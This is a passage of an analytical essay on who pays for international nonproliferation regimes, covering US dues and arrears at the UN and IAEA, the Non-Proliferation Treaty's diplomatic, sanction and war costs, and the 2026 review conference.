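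The withdrawals saved little money. The 66 bodies had received less than 3 percent of what the United States gave to international organizations in 2023, according to a count by Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). The larger change was in the organizations the United States did not leave. The Center for Global Development was glad that it had stayed in most of the major ones, but called its funding for them critically low.

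#### The fight over dues

In his April 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, Schaefer noted that the United States must pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and about 26 percent of its peacekeeping budget, together roughly $2.2 billion in 2026. The countries with the lowest dues pay less than $40,000 and have the same vote in the General Assembly. In 2024 the United States also gave the UN system $11 billion in voluntary contributions, while China gave $265 million. However, the 22 percent is a ceiling that keeps the American rate below the country's share of world income, about a quarter.

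Schaefer argued that withholding money works. During the past year of American nonpayment, the UN cut its regular budget by $270 million, eliminated more than 2,900 posts and reduced peacekeeping budgets by 15 percent. Other governments will believe a dominant power's threat to stop paying if they think it no longer values what it is paying for, although Olson thought such threats were empty. Schaefer quotes an observer who reported that Security Council members went along with Washington partly because they feared Trump would abandon the UN altogether.

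A hostile legislature can have the same effect. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator must satisfy both foreign governments and people at home. A negotiator whose legislature will reject a bad deal can sometimes get a better one. In the late 1990s Congress refused to pay overdue US dues to the UN unless it made reforms, and in 2000 the General Assembly lowered the maximum share of the regular budget that any one country pays from 25 to 22 percent.

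At the same hearing, Peter Yeo, president of the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN, said that the UN was already serious about reform. The UN holds that its charter legally obliges members to pay these dues (Mishra, 2026, *UN's 'responsibility to deliver' will not waver*). Schaefer himself warned that the United States must pay when it gets the reforms it asked for. He also complained that Trump's review of international organizations had dragged on for more than a year and that the administration had mostly not explained its choices.

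The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) describes a similar split in Congress. Some members want to pay UN dues in full and on time, partly because they worry that China or Russia will gain the influence that the United States gives up. Others question whether the country should fund the UN at all. By April 30, 2026, the United States owed about $4.3 billion in regular and peacekeeping dues, roughly two thirds of all member states' unpaid dues.

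The best evidence for the domestic view is how often US policy toward international bodies has flipped. Trump moved to leave the World Health Organization in his first term and did leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. President Biden reversed both decisions, and Trump then reversed Biden's. No obvious change in American power explains these reversals. But the administration that left 66 bodies also asked Congress to fund the IAEA and the OPCW, although the United States has often paid its dues to inspectorates late. Support for inspecting other countries' weapons programs seems to depend less on who is president than support for the UN in general does.

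### Why some controls lose support at home

Olson's argument about free riding also applies within a country. Suppose that an export control costs five chip companies $2 billion each and gives each of 340 million Americans safety worth $50. The country loses $10 billion and gains $17 billion. Each company could spend $100 million on lobbying against the control and, if it won, save far more than it spent. Chip companies already lobby this way on a smaller scale. Hardly any citizen would give up an evening to defend $50 worth of safety. Citizens also don't see the attack that a control prevented, while a company sees its lost sales in its next quarterly report.

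Operating costs are easier to sustain than forgone trade, because they are small and spread across all taxpayers.

In Britain, by contrast, these forces mostly favored the antislavery campaign. Its supporters were organized, with 1,300 local societies by 1831. In 1833 they sent Parliament petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Shoppers who paid more for sugar were scattered, and the planters, who lost the most individually, received compensation. Kaufmann and Pape found that opponents mobilized the public effectively only once, against the sugar duties, which Parliament equalized in 1846. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba then rose sharply, and slave exports from West Africa reached more than 78,000 a year, close to their record.

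A government that wanted lasting AI controls could compensate the companies that lose sales, as Parliament paid the planters, but this would raise the cost. It could also rely on an organized group of supporters, which might be easier to recruit than the British one, since people who fear dangerous AI are mostly afraid for themselves and their own country. But the Dissenters believed their country was in danger too, and they needed decades of organizing and a closely divided Parliament to succeed.

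The four views lead to different expectations about what a leader will pay for and how long it will continue.

| View | Why the leader pays | Which parts of the bill it pays | When it stops | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large enough state pays alone | Its share of the common benefit exceeds the whole cost | Any part that returns more to the leader than it costs, though less than the world needs | Its share of the benefit falls below the cost | A leader that knows it would gain refuses to pay |
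| The leader pays for its own advantage | Other states' restraint protects its lead | Export controls, enforcement and inducements, with allies covering what they can; little self-restraint | It loses its lead, or someone offers more for an exemption | The leader accepts costly limits on itself without getting an advantage in return |
| A few powers must pay together | Each gains more from a joint deal than from cheating | A share of inspections and enforcement against third countries; self-restraint only if the others match it | A partner cheats, or fears what its rivals gain | One power builds and sustains a regime while its main rivals undermine it |
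| Domestic politics decides | A group that the government needs wants the regime | Costs that fall on willing, scattered or politically weak groups | The government changes, or the losers organize | Governments with opposing supporters keep paying the same costs |

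## What the nuclear treaty cost the United States and what it gained

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so we can compare these expectations with more than half a century of American behavior. Most members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The treaty lets five members keep their weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. It has 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

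The treaty's terms required the United States to give up very little, because it already had a huge arsenal and inspectors could not take it away. Its costs came from persuading more than 180 governments to join, rewarding some of them, and punishing others that still wanted a bomb.

### Persuading governments to join

Some countries joined the treaty at once and others took decades. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Gibbons attributes the difference mainly to how hard the United States tried to get them to join and how close each country already was to the US-led international order. She calls this closeness embeddedness and sorts countries into four levels by how well their interests and values match Washington's. Security fears, the treaty's fairness and domestic politics explained less of the difference in the cases she studied.

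The United States usually needed only low-cost diplomacy, such as a message from an embassy, to persuade countries with close ties to it. Others required high-cost diplomacy, such as a personal request from one national leader to another, or a positive inducement, such as help with nuclear power. The last tool was coercion, which Gibbons expected Washington to use mainly on its adversaries. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, Shaw's (2022) review of the book, gives threats to withhold other aid as an example of coercion.

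Gibbons studied eleven decisions by five countries about joining the treaty, extending it permanently in 1995, or accepting the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and information. A dash in the table marks a decision she did not study.

| Country | Relationship with the United States | Joined the treaty | Permanent extension | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
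| Japan | Very close | 1976 | Supported | Accepted |
| Indonesia | In between | 1979 | Resisted | Accepted |
| Egypt | In between | 1981 | Resisted | Refused |
| South Africa | In between | – | Supported | – |
| Cuba | Hostile | 2002 | – | – |

Even Japan took six years to ratify the treaty after signing it. Gibbons thinks Japan might have moved faster if President Nixon had shown more interest, and that a strong request from him might also have brought Indonesia in sooner. In 1995 Indonesia wanted the nuclear powers to accept a test ban and other commitments in return for the treaty's extension. American diplomats persuaded South Africa not to back this demand, and the countries without nuclear weapons got no legally binding promises.

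Cuba joined the treaty after refusing for more than thirty years. In May 2002 John Bolton, a State Department official, accused Cuba of having a biological weapons program, while the Bush administration was threatening Iraq over similar accusations. That September, Cuba announced that it would join. Gibbons infers that Cuba feared an attack.

In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), reviewers debated Gibbons's book with her. One of them, Tom Sauer, thought the evidence on Cuba was weak because the country was short of energy and considering nuclear power. An American scientific commission that visited in October 2002 also found no biological weapons program. Gibbons replied that governments almost never admit giving in to an enemy, and that the United States had invaded Iraq despite finding no weapons there. Her explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on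 timing.

#### How much of this was coercion

Nicholas Miller, who studies nonproliferation sanctions, argued in the same roundtable that Gibbons understated the role of coercion. The United States and Canada hinted that Japan could lose its supply of nuclear technology if it did not ratify, and Washington also threatened Egypt and South Africa. A personal appeal from an American president may also carry an implied threat. Gibbons conceded much of this. She said that if she started again, she might distinguish private coercion, which Washington also uses on its friends, from public coercion, which it mostly saves for its enemies.

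Sukin (2023), reviewing *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, notes that American threats to withdraw military support in the 1970s probably helped bring South Korea into the treaty, even though it was a valuable ally.

The United States loses little by privately coercing a friendly country if that country gives in. But the threat works only because the country depends on American troops, trade or technology, and the United States had spent a good deal to create that dependence.

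#### How much other countries did

Michal Onderco, another reviewer, argued that the United States had important help from European governments, which persuaded many countries to support the treaty's extension in 1995 and joined Washington in pressing Ukraine to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Sukin adds that the Soviet Union brought in its own allies and that Mexico's leadership made the treaty more attractive to countries without the bomb.

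Gibbons agreed she could have emphasized the allies' role more. She still considers the United States the most important actor, and thinks the Soviet Union, and later Russia, worked on their own region while free riding on American efforts elsewhere. When American officials raised Cuba's membership, the Soviet foreign minister said it did not concern his country. The superpowers colluded to write the treaty, but the United States did more of the work of spreading it.

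In her view, the regime needs a powerful state to bring others into negotiations and enforce the rules, but that state doesn't have to be the United States.

### What the inducements cost

The diplomacy itself was cheap. According to Sauer, the 1998 budget of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which included the US government's nonproliferation desk, was $35 million, about half of one percent of the $7.5 billion he lists for strategic nuclear forces. Sauer takes this as a sign that nonproliferation was never a high priority. The small budget may also mean that a dominant power can do a lot of persuading with a small staff.

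Security guarantees cost far more, but most of that spending would have happened anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the Pentagon spent $20.9 billion on its military presence in Japan and $13.4 billion on its presence in South Korea from 2016 through 2019. The two countries contributed another $18.4 billion, about a third of the combined total. American troops are there to deter North Korea and China, and would be useful even if neither host country could build nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation explains only part of the cost, and nobody can say precisely how much.

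The United States promised much less to Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send about 1,900 strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return it received reactor fuel, American money and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. The assurances did not commit the United States to defend Ukraine. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Several scholars doubt that Ukraine could have kept the warheads or deterred Russia with them. Other governments may still conclude that such promises are worth little, so the next country to disarm could ask for a stronger guarantee.

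The United States also paid to secure weapons across the former Soviet Union. The Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress created in 1991 with up to $400 million from the defense budget, helped dismantle missiles, guard warheads and destroy bombers. Sauer puts its 1998 budget at $400 million. By the early 2010s, the Defense, Energy and State departments had together spent well over $10 billion on this kind of work. The spending for scientists was smaller, and other governments shared it. The European Union and Japan helped fund a center in Moscow that, like the one in Ukraine, gave weapons scientists civilian work.

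Some inducements paid for themselves. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of bomb-grade uranium into reactor fuel, which American power companies bought over the next twenty years. Russia earned about $17 billion, and the companies got fuel they would otherwise have had to buy elsewhere.

Civil nuclear help also brought export orders to American reactor builders. It risked teaching countries how to make bombs, and India used Canadian and American help in its 1974 test. But Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear power were no more likely than others to seek or get weapons. Power programs attract inspectors and spies, and leave a country with more to lose if suppliers cut it off.

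When the United States refused to sell, however, another supplier could take the business. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with reactors, along with uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction technology that Washington would not let American companies offer. The Carter administration pressed Bonn to cancel the deal, but Bonn refused.

### Threats that the United States rarely had to carry out

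On the surface, American sanctions against nuclear programs have a poor record. According to Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders, Coe and colleagues discuss in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (2019), sanctions stopped a program already under way in only 3 of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record hides most of what sanctions achieve. A government that expects sanctions to hurt it badly will not start a bomb program, so nobody imposes them on it. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that sanctions cannot hurt much.

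Suppose 20 governments each think a bomb is worth 10. Sanctions would cost 15 for the 16 that depend on American trade and protection, but only 5 for the other four. If all of them believe the threat, the 16 never start and the four build their bombs under sanctions. The policy stops 80 percent of the possible programs, but a count of only the sanctions imposed would show four failures and no successes. The policy also costs the United States little, because it has to punish four countries instead of 20.

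Miller tested this with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made sanctions against proliferators much more likely. Before then, even dependent countries could hope that Washington would tolerate their programs. Afterward, the countries that depended most on the United States rarely started programs. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* notes that nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since.

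South Korea and Taiwan had begun nuclear weapons programs before the new laws and gave them up under pressure. American officials made Taiwan stop work on plutonium extraction in 1976 and 1977. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was a CIA informant fled to the United States, they made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. Miller argues in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that sanctions can stop an existing program when the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

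The timing makes the effect hard to isolate. By the late 1970s, most countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main exporters of nuclear technology had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit what they sold. Miller accounted for treaty membership and still found that dependence on the United States mattered. But Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the 2019 roundtable, suspected that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 might also reflect wider effects of the treaty. Julia Macdonald raised the same problem about the suppliers' group.

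Andrew Coe disputed Miller's conclusion that inducements work less well than sanctions. A reward for stopping should have the same effect as an equal penalty for continuing, as long as the government believes it will get the reward only if it stops. France and Pakistan both expected American help whether or not they gave up their programs, so the offers gave them no reason to stop.

A threat must also be conditional, since a country has no reason to comply if sanctions will continue anyway. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and sometimes lifting sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons, so that other governments see a reason to stop pursuing them.

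### When the threats failed

#### Pakistan's exemption

Washington suspended most aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its uranium enrichment program. It set the issue aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the sanctions for six years, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion package of economic and military aid. A second package of about $4 billion followed in 1987.

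Congress tried to limit the exemption. From 1985, the Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so through 1989. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify, and aid stopped that October. By then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

The waiver spared the United States a quarrel with Pakistan in the 1980s, but the United States has since had far more trouble with the countries that bought Pakistan's enrichment technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the enrichment program, sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone in the 1970s, when he was stealing designs from an enrichment company there.

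#### Iraq and Iran

The wars were by far the largest cost, if they count as a cost of the treaty at all. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to destroy weapons programs that turned out not to exist. The Congressional Research Service put the cost at $815 billion through 2014. Nearly 4,500 American troops died, along with hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

S. M. Amadae, another reviewer of Gibbons's book, counts the Iraq War as a cost of nonproliferation and objects that Gibbons never shows the nonproliferation regime was worth it. She also cites the claim that sanctions against Iraq in the 1990s killed half a million children. That figure is unreliable. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the survey behind it. Campbell Craig, who introduced the reviews, thinks the nonproliferation regime gave American and British hawks an excuse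 for a war they wanted anyway. If he is right, only part of the war's $815 billion cost should be attributed to nonproliferation, though the nonproliferation regime still helped make the war possible.

The case for counting Iran is stronger because Iran had a large enrichment program. The 2015 deal limited it mainly in exchange for sanctions relief, which cost the American taxpayer little. After the United States left the deal, Iran enriched uranium far beyond its limits. The United States raided Iran in June 2025, and in early 2026 it and Israel began a wider war. Nobody knows whether the deal would have lasted, but keeping it would have cost much less than the raid and the war.

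| Item | Amount | How much of it was for nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1998 | $35 million | Part; it also worked on American and Russian arms control |
| Nunn-Lugar program, 1998 | $400 million | Most |
| American forces in Japan and South Korea, 2016–2019 | $34.3 billion, plus $18.4 billion from the hosts | A small part |
| Iraq war, through 2014 | $815 billion | Disputed |

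### The promise to disarm

The United States has given up little by restraining itself. Its stockpile shrank from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000, but mostly because of agreements with Moscow and the end of the Cold War. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The world still has about 12,000 nuclear weapons.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that President Trump never answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated. China, Russia and the United States are all building new nuclear forces.

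So far, slow progress on disarmament has not much reduced support for the treaty. Gibbons found little sign that promises to disarm persuaded countries to join, and countries extended the treaty in 1995 although the United States had not yet accepted a test ban. She still recommends that the nuclear powers take disarmament more seriously. Miller asked why disarmament should matter now if it had not mattered before. Gibbons answered that frustration has been growing since the Cold War, and that a weaker United States will be less able to overcome it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

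Sauer thinks the bargain has already failed and argues that dissatisfied countries should leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Gibbons replied that countries that left would lose the assurance that their neighbors are not building bombs. The nuclear powers have probably got away with breaking their promise to pursue disarmament for so long because countries without nuclear weapons gain more from their neighbors' restraint than they would from punishing Washington.

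### Who gained the most

The treaty protects many people outside the United States. If South Korea or Taiwan had built a bomb, the countries nearest to it would have faced the greatest danger. But the treaty also preserves the freedom of action that Gavin described, and few countries have as much of it to lose as the United States. As Amadae recounts, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig uses this to explain why the United States opposes proliferation everywhere, while other nuclear powers care mainly about their own regions. China, which had no such reach in the 1960s, openly favored the spread of nuclear weapons because it would constrain the United States, which is good evidence that the United States had the most to lose.

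How much the regime achieved is still in dispute. Sauer calls it a failure if every country that has built a bomb since the treaty counts against it. He also counts seven nuclear programs that the United States was unable or unwilling to stop. Gibbons prefers to start from the fact that more than 30 countries pursued the bomb to some extent and only nine have it. Several statistical studies find that the treaty reduced proliferation even after controlling for the kinds of countries that join it. Gibbons's measure seems fairer, although some of those 30 would have given up without American pressure.

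By a rough calculation, the routine spending could easily pay for itself. If a nuclear attack on an American city would cost the United States $1 trillion, a policy costing $1 billion a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points, even without counting any benefit to other countries. By the same measure, the Iraq war would have been worthwhile only if it prevented an attack that was more than 80 percent likely.

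The reviewers disagreed sharply about the price of the regime because they counted different things. Onderco counted diplomacy and alliances, and concluded that the regime was relatively cheap to maintain. Amadae, reviewing the same book, counted Iraq as a cost.

### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to review it. At the 2026 conference, held in New York from April 27 to May 22, they failed to agree on a final document. Oliver Meier, in the same issue of *Arms Control Today* as Kimball, reports that the United States and Iran blocked any compromise over Iran's nuclear program and the American and Israeli attacks on it. An American delegate, John Zadrozny, said in the closing session that the world may have seen "the end of the relevancy of the review conference process."

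The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed, so this failure cannot be blamed only on a leader that no longer wants to support the treaty. The United States, Britain and Canada blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Russia blocked it in 2022 over its war in Ukraine. Members last agreed in 2010 on steps to strengthen the treaty.

In 2026, nobody did the work of building a consensus. Meier writes that this tedious and politically burdensome job had usually fallen to the United States, and that no other country or group was willing and able to take over. Some allies seemed afraid even to try. Belgium, Germany, South Korea and others had signed a statement on gender and nuclear policy in 2022, when Washington supported it, but did not sign a similar one in 2026. Only six countries sent a minister or someone more senior, less than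 half as many as in 2022.

The United States was still paying for nonproliferation, but it was spending heavily on attacking Iran's nuclear program while neglecting the much cheaper work of diplomacy. A nonproliferation regime can survive that for some time. Some observers had feared that Iran would leave the treaty, but it stayed, and every delegation agreed to continue the review process. But the members could not adapt the rules to new problems, and governments that see no progress may become less willing to report each other or accept stricter inspections.

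### How the four views fare

The view that a large enough state will pay by itself explains the routine costs fairly well. The United States did most of the persuading and paid for most of the early work on Soviet weapons, and its own share of the benefit was easily worth both. The view's main weakness is that other countries paid more than it predicts. Japan and South Korea covered about a third of the cost of the American forces on their soil, and European governments put money and diplomacy into the same goals. A share in common safety also doesn't explain why Washington worked so hard to stop friendly countries from getting nuclear weapons, since those countries would probably never have attacked it.

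The suspicious view that the leader pays to gain an advantage for itself fits more of the record. The United States paid for controls and threats that kept others from getting the bomb, refused most limits on itself, and excused Pakistan when other goals mattered more. It opposed a South Korean or Taiwanese bomb to keep control of events in Asia, a motive Gavin attributes to American policy in general. The view fits Iraq less well, because Iraq cost the United States far more than any advantage it gained.

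Cooperation between a few powers mattered most at the beginning and in the former Soviet Union, where Washington could not have disarmed Ukraine without Moscow's help. Over the next three decades, the United States sustained much of the regime while Russia contributed less and less. This fits Keohane's point that regimes are easier to keep than to create. The failures of 2022 and 2026 are a warning about the next stage, in which the main powers block each other's proposals as well as free ride.

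Domestic politics explains the changes in American policy better than it explains the policy itself. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the 1970s, after presidents had often preferred to keep their options open. Nixon cared little about the treaty, Reagan exempted Pakistan, and Trump abandoned a deal with Iran that Obama had made. Elizabeth Saunders, who introduced the 2019 roundtable, notes that presidents are tempted to drop commitments made by the other party. Yet every administration since the 1970s has opposed new nuclear states in principle, and most have spent money on stopping them. They disagreed much more about which countries deserved an exception and whether to use money, sanctions or bombs.

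## Who has paid for weapons inspectors

Spending on inspectors is easier to trace than spending on troops or wars, because international agencies employ the inspectors, publish budgets and list which governments have paid. Inspectors are also cheap. *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016) repeats an American laboratory's estimate that the whole IAEA cost about as much in 2011 as a single F-22 fighter jet. Inspectors should therefore be the part of a regime that a dominant power is most likely to pay for without much argument.

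### How the IAEA raises its money

Each of the IAEA's 180 member states has a legal duty to contribute to the agency's regular budget. Staff draft the budget, the 35 governments on the board negotiate it, and the full membership adopts it in September. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the 2026 regular budget at €442.1 million. Nuclear verification, which includes the inspectors, gets €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the operating budget. The rest goes to safety and security, to help with nuclear power, medicine and farming, and to administration.

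The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows how the agency divides its regular budget among its members. The agency starts from the UN's rates, which depend mainly on national income, with discounts for poor countries and a ceiling of 22 percent. It raises the American rate from 22 to 25 percent and leaves 21 countries at the UN minimum of 0.001 percent. The other members cover the remaining 74.979 percent. Their UN rates add up to 77.944 percent, so the agency multiplies each rate by 74.979/77.944, or about 0.962.

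Japan's UN rate of 6.93 percent, for example, becomes a base rate of 6.67 percent. Japan pays that share of the €266.6 million for everything except safeguards, or €17.8 million. The same share of the €172.4 million for safeguards would be €11.5 million, but Japan pays slightly more to make up for other countries' discounts.

#### Shielding

Since the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency has charged poorer members a reduced rate for safeguards and left richer ones to cover the difference, a practice it calls shielding. In 2006 members began to phase out the discounts, giving countries between 7 and 25 years to reach their full rates. Only those on the 25-year schedule still get a discount. In 2026 they pay 88 percent of their base rate toward safeguards, and they should reach 100 percent in 2032. Thirty-two richer members cover the shortfall.

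The discount is now small. A country with a base rate of 1 percent saves about €207,000, or less than 5 percent of the €4.39 million it would otherwise owe.

Findlay argued in 2016 that shielding no longer made sense, and that it let some large beneficiaries of inspections, most notably China, pay too little. That complaint is much weaker now, because China's economic growth has roughly quadrupled its UN rate since 2015, to 20 percent. Even if China still got the shielding discount, it would save only about €4 million a year.

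#### Voluntary contributions and the voting rule

The agency's plans for 2026 cost €758.9 million, of which the regular budget covers 58 percent. The agency also expects €129.1 million for technical cooperation, its aid to mostly poorer members, nearly all of it from voluntary contributions. The remaining €159.4 million of operating work and €28.2 million of investment will happen only if donors pay for them.

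The agency's only penalty for unpaid dues is loss of the member's vote. Under its statute, reprinted in the IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l’AIEA* (2025), this happens once a member owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two years. The other members can waive the penalty if the country fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

### Whether small countries exploit the large ones

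Olson and Zeckhauser found that bigger NATO allies carried a heavier burden, and described a tendency for the small to exploit the great. The table tests for this pattern at the IAEA by comparing the base rates of its ten largest payers with their shares of world output and nuclear electricity. The base rates are the UN's current rates multiplied by 0.962. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that the UN's food agency uses those UN rates almost unchanged.

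| Country | IAEA base rate, 2026 | Share of world output, 2025 | Share of nuclear electricity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | about 26% | about 29% |
| China | 19.2% | 17% | 16% |
| Japan | 6.7% | 4% | 3% |
| Germany | 5.5% | 4% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% | 3% | 1% |
| France | 3.7% | 3% | 14% |
| Italy | 2.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Canada | 2.4% | 2% | 3% |
| South Korea | 2.3% | 2% | 7% |
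| Russia | 2.0% | 2% | 8% |

The dues show little sign of exploitation. The United States pays about €110 million, roughly in line with its share of the world economy and less than its share of the world's nuclear power. Japan and Germany pay well over their share of world output, because the UN's formula shifts some of the burden from poor countries to rich ones. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but still pays more than France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

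Share of output may also be the wrong comparison. If Gavin is right that nonproliferation mainly protects American freedom of action, the United States gets most of the benefit while other countries pay three quarters of the cost.

Voluntary contributions are the best evidence for exploitation. If the United States gave half of the €159.4 million the agency wants from donors for its operations, it would pay about €190 million in all, or 32 percent of dues and operating donations combined. That would still be only slightly above its share of nuclear power.

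Washington has also sometimes agreed to pay more than it had to. Findlay recounts that when Congress lowered the American share at UN organizations to 22 percent in 1999, it made an exception for the IAEA. A later law said that funding for the agency should be "commensurate with the criticality of its mission." The exception costs the United States about €13 million a year, which other members would otherwise cover. The sum is small, but the exception suggests that Congress saw the agency as different from the rest of the UN.

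### How the largest payers froze the budget

In the earlier model, where each state pays a fixed percentage of the budget, a state whose share of the benefit is at least as large as its share of the bill votes for a budget at least as large as the efficient one. The United States and its allies have mostly voted for budgets smaller than that.

Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, trace this to the Geneva Group, made up of mostly Western governments that pay most of the UN system's bills. The group has met since the 1960s to hold down the costs of UN agencies. In the 1980s it began to insist on zero real growth, which lets a budget rise only as fast as prices. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which doesn't let a budget rise at all.

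The IAEA's budget barely grew in real terms for thirty years, with occasional exceptions. Findlay, who interviewed officials and diplomats, wrote that this kept the agency compact and forced it to look for savings, but seriously damaged its buildings, staffing and ability to adopt modern tools.

For 2026 and 2027 the agency proposed another budget with zero real growth, but its members would accept only zero nominal growth. That cut the plan by 3.8 percent a year, or €51 million over the two years. If prices kept rising by 3.8 percent a year, a frozen budget would lose nearly a third of its buying power in ten years. The agency has gained 20 members in the last ten years and now applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material.

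#### Why they wanted it frozen

One reason is that the members who pay most of the IAEA's budget hold a minority of the votes. If its budget rises by €1 million, the United States pays about €250,000 more and a country at the minimum rate pays €10 more. Poorer members have therefore long pushed for more technical cooperation, and many resist spending more on safeguards unless technical cooperation grows too, a link Findlay calls stultifying.

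The link between verification and technical cooperation spending doesn't explain why the largest payers would freeze spending on inspectors. If the agency adds €2 for verification and must also add €2 for technical cooperation to win poorer members' votes, the United States pays about €1 of the €4 and gets €2 worth of inspection. Giving that €1 directly to the inspectors would buy only €1 worth. Even with the link, a larger regular budget is the cheaper way for the United States to buy inspections.

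Carlson and Tilemann write that the Geneva Group imposed zero growth on UN bodies regardless of their roles or importance. It seems to have applied the same rule to the World Health Organization and the IAEA, though their work is quite different and the WHO's budget was about eleven times the IAEA's when Findlay compared them. A blanket rule is easier to defend in negotiations than a judgment about each agency, because any exception invites requests for others.

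#### What the voluntary money bought

Governments that froze the regular budget then paid separately for the programs they considered vital. The United States has long been one of the largest donors, and China now also gives a large amount. American support often consists of studies, equipment and experts on loan, so some of the money stays with American laboratories and companies.

Donating makes the most sense for programs that get a small share of the regular budget. Nuclear safety and security get 10 percent of operating funds. If the regular budget grew by €4, the United States would pay about €1 and the program would get 39 cents. A donor that cared only about this program would do better to give it the €1 directly. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) says the agency's nuclear security work still relies too much on voluntary money.

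A voluntary donor can choose the project, lend its own people, and stop paying without breaking a legal obligation. Findlay found that voluntary money filled gaps but distorted the agency's planning and priorities. Carlson and Tilemann warn that it can make the agency less neutral and give donors too much influence. All three know the agency well, and Carlson used to run Australia's safeguards office. But these are general judgments. Showing that a donor changed where inspectors went or what they reported would require records of particular decisions.

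The largest payers also influence the regular budget. The agency's managers brief them on the draft early in the year, and they can comment on it line by line.

### The arrears of 2023 to 2026

The IAEA asks for dues at the start of the year, but the United States, its largest contributor, usually pays much later. Since the early 1980s, the United States has paid each year's dues to many international organizations from the budget for the fiscal year that starts that October. The change let the government postpone one year's payments, and agencies have waited for American money every summer since.

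In September 2023, Director General Rafael Grossi told the IAEA board that the agency would run out of money within a month. Members owed more than €200 million, and 44 percent of them were behind, including the major donors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He said the only similar crisis had been in 1995, and he thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. Members then paid, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

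The problem returned in late 2025. In November the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) noted that all EU members had paid in full. At the end of the year other governments still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase unprecedented. A full year of American dues is about €110 million.

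In June 2026 Grossi warned that the IAEA could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including those with the largest dues, had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The United States and China together are responsible for about 45 percent of the budget, and Carlson and Tilemann write that both have increasingly paid late. They call the delays "bullying behaviour" and note that Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time.

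The agency was still operating after mid-August, and its members met in Vienna in September as usual, but Carlson and Tilemann described an ongoing financial crisis that month. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* about reported American limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies. The State Department had said that both directly advance American national security.

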